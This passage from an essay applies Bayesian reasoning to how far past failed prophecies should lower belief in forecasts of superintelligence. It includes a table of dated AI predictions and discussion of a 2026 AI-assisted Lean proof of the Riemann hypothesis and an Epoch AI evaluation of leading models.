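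The problem doesn't excuse failed forecasts of anything less than extinction. If Christ had returned in 1844, many people would have witnessed it. If bombing had killed 600,000 people in Britain, more than 40 million others would have survived to report it. People would also notice if machines became better than them at nearly everything, unless the machines killed everyone first. A forecaster who expects superintelligence to cause extinction usually also predicts earlier events, such as machines that can do AI research unaided, and the record of those predictions can be checked.

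### What a record of failures is worth

Suppose that before looking at any history you give forecasts that someone will build a superintelligence within twenty years a 10 per cent chance of being right, and hold that view about as firmly as if you had seen one success in ten cases. A standard way to learn from the record is to add the real cases to these ten imaginary ones, so after *n* failures and no successes, the chance is 1/(10 + *n*).

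The chance falls to 1 in 100 if you count 90 failed prophecies of every sort, but only to 1 in 20 if you think just ten of them resemble the new forecast. Adding more failures never lowers it to taw's zero, which is useful because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

Now suppose you learn something about AI that is 20 times as likely if the forecast is right as if it is wrong. To update, you multiply the odds by 20.

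| Failures you count | Chance before the new evidence | Odds afterwards | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1% | 20 to 99 | 17% |
| 10 | 5% | 20 to 19 | 51% |

Two people can therefore agree about the new evidence and still disagree about the forecast, because only one of them counts Miller.

A second piece of evidence as strong as the first would raise the probability from 17 per cent to 80 per cent, but only if it were independent. Miller's calculations weren't independent of one another, because they all relied on his way of reading prophecy. Charts of chip speeds, spending and test scores aren't fully independent either if they all support the forecast only on the assumption that present trends will continue.

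### Dated forecasts of AI

Forecasts of thinking machines have a record of their own, which is more relevant than Miller's.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams, historian, 1909 | Technical progress becomes "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 | Wrong |
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a person can do within 20 years | Wrong |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine is more likely than not before 2000 | It didn't arrive |
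| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | People have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years | Not obviously true by 2023 |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1999 | A machine reaches human-level intelligence by 2029 | Still open |

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces Adams's forecast to the growth of coal mining, which Adams extended to thought. Vinge's forecast is hard to judge because "the means" could refer to the computers of 2023 or to knowing what to do with them. The latest date he gave was 2030, so he may still be roughly right.

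A prediction that comes true late is different from one that doesn't come true at all. In 1958 Simon and a colleague, Allen Newell, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, so they were badly wrong about the date but right about what machines could do. Miller's prediction still hasn't come true.

Sceptics have made failed predictions too. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, thinks growth usually follows an S-curve, which levels off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to stop rising at about 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at around 92 per cent and still rising. Modis had called his forecast notional, but it shows that assuming growth will level off is as much of a gamble as assuming it will continue.

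In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the forecast, regardless of when the forecast was made. A date in that range is soon enough to interest an audience, but the forecaster is unlikely to face much embarrassment if it proves wrong. The paper also reported that experts' forecasts were similar to everyone else's, but Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

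Asking more experts doesn't necessarily help. Bostrom's 2014 book relied on surveys, and Fisher and Severini note that only 31 per cent of the people approached answered. Most of them came from conferences that the surveys' creators ran, so they probably took the idea more seriously than other researchers.

By late 2026, AI had done some things that would have astonished Simon. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that he had found it with Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is 17 million lines of Lean,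 a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified it the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Three days before the proof came out, the research group Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Epoch gave six leading models tasks from its own work, and no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

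These results are compatible. A computer can check whether a model's proof is correct, but nobody has an automatic test for whether a report makes the right point. If that explains the difference, AI may stay far ahead in mathematics while improving more slowly at work that takes judgement to assess. A system that falls short of Epoch's staff isn't yet a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

Someone who had put the chance of superintelligence at 1 per cent because Miller was wrong should still raise that estimate in light of the proof, though it is less clear by how much. Deep Blue also beat the best human at something difficult, but it could do nothing else. Claude can prove theorems, write software and analyse a data centre, so its success in mathematics is better evidence of general ability than Deep Blue's success in chess. Epoch's result should lower the estimate again somewhat.

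Kurzweil's deadline is 2029 and Vinge's outer limit is 2030. If both dates pass and machines still can't do the ordinary work of a research group, those failures should count against current predictions about AI much more than Miller's does, because they would concern the same technology and the same way of forecasting it.
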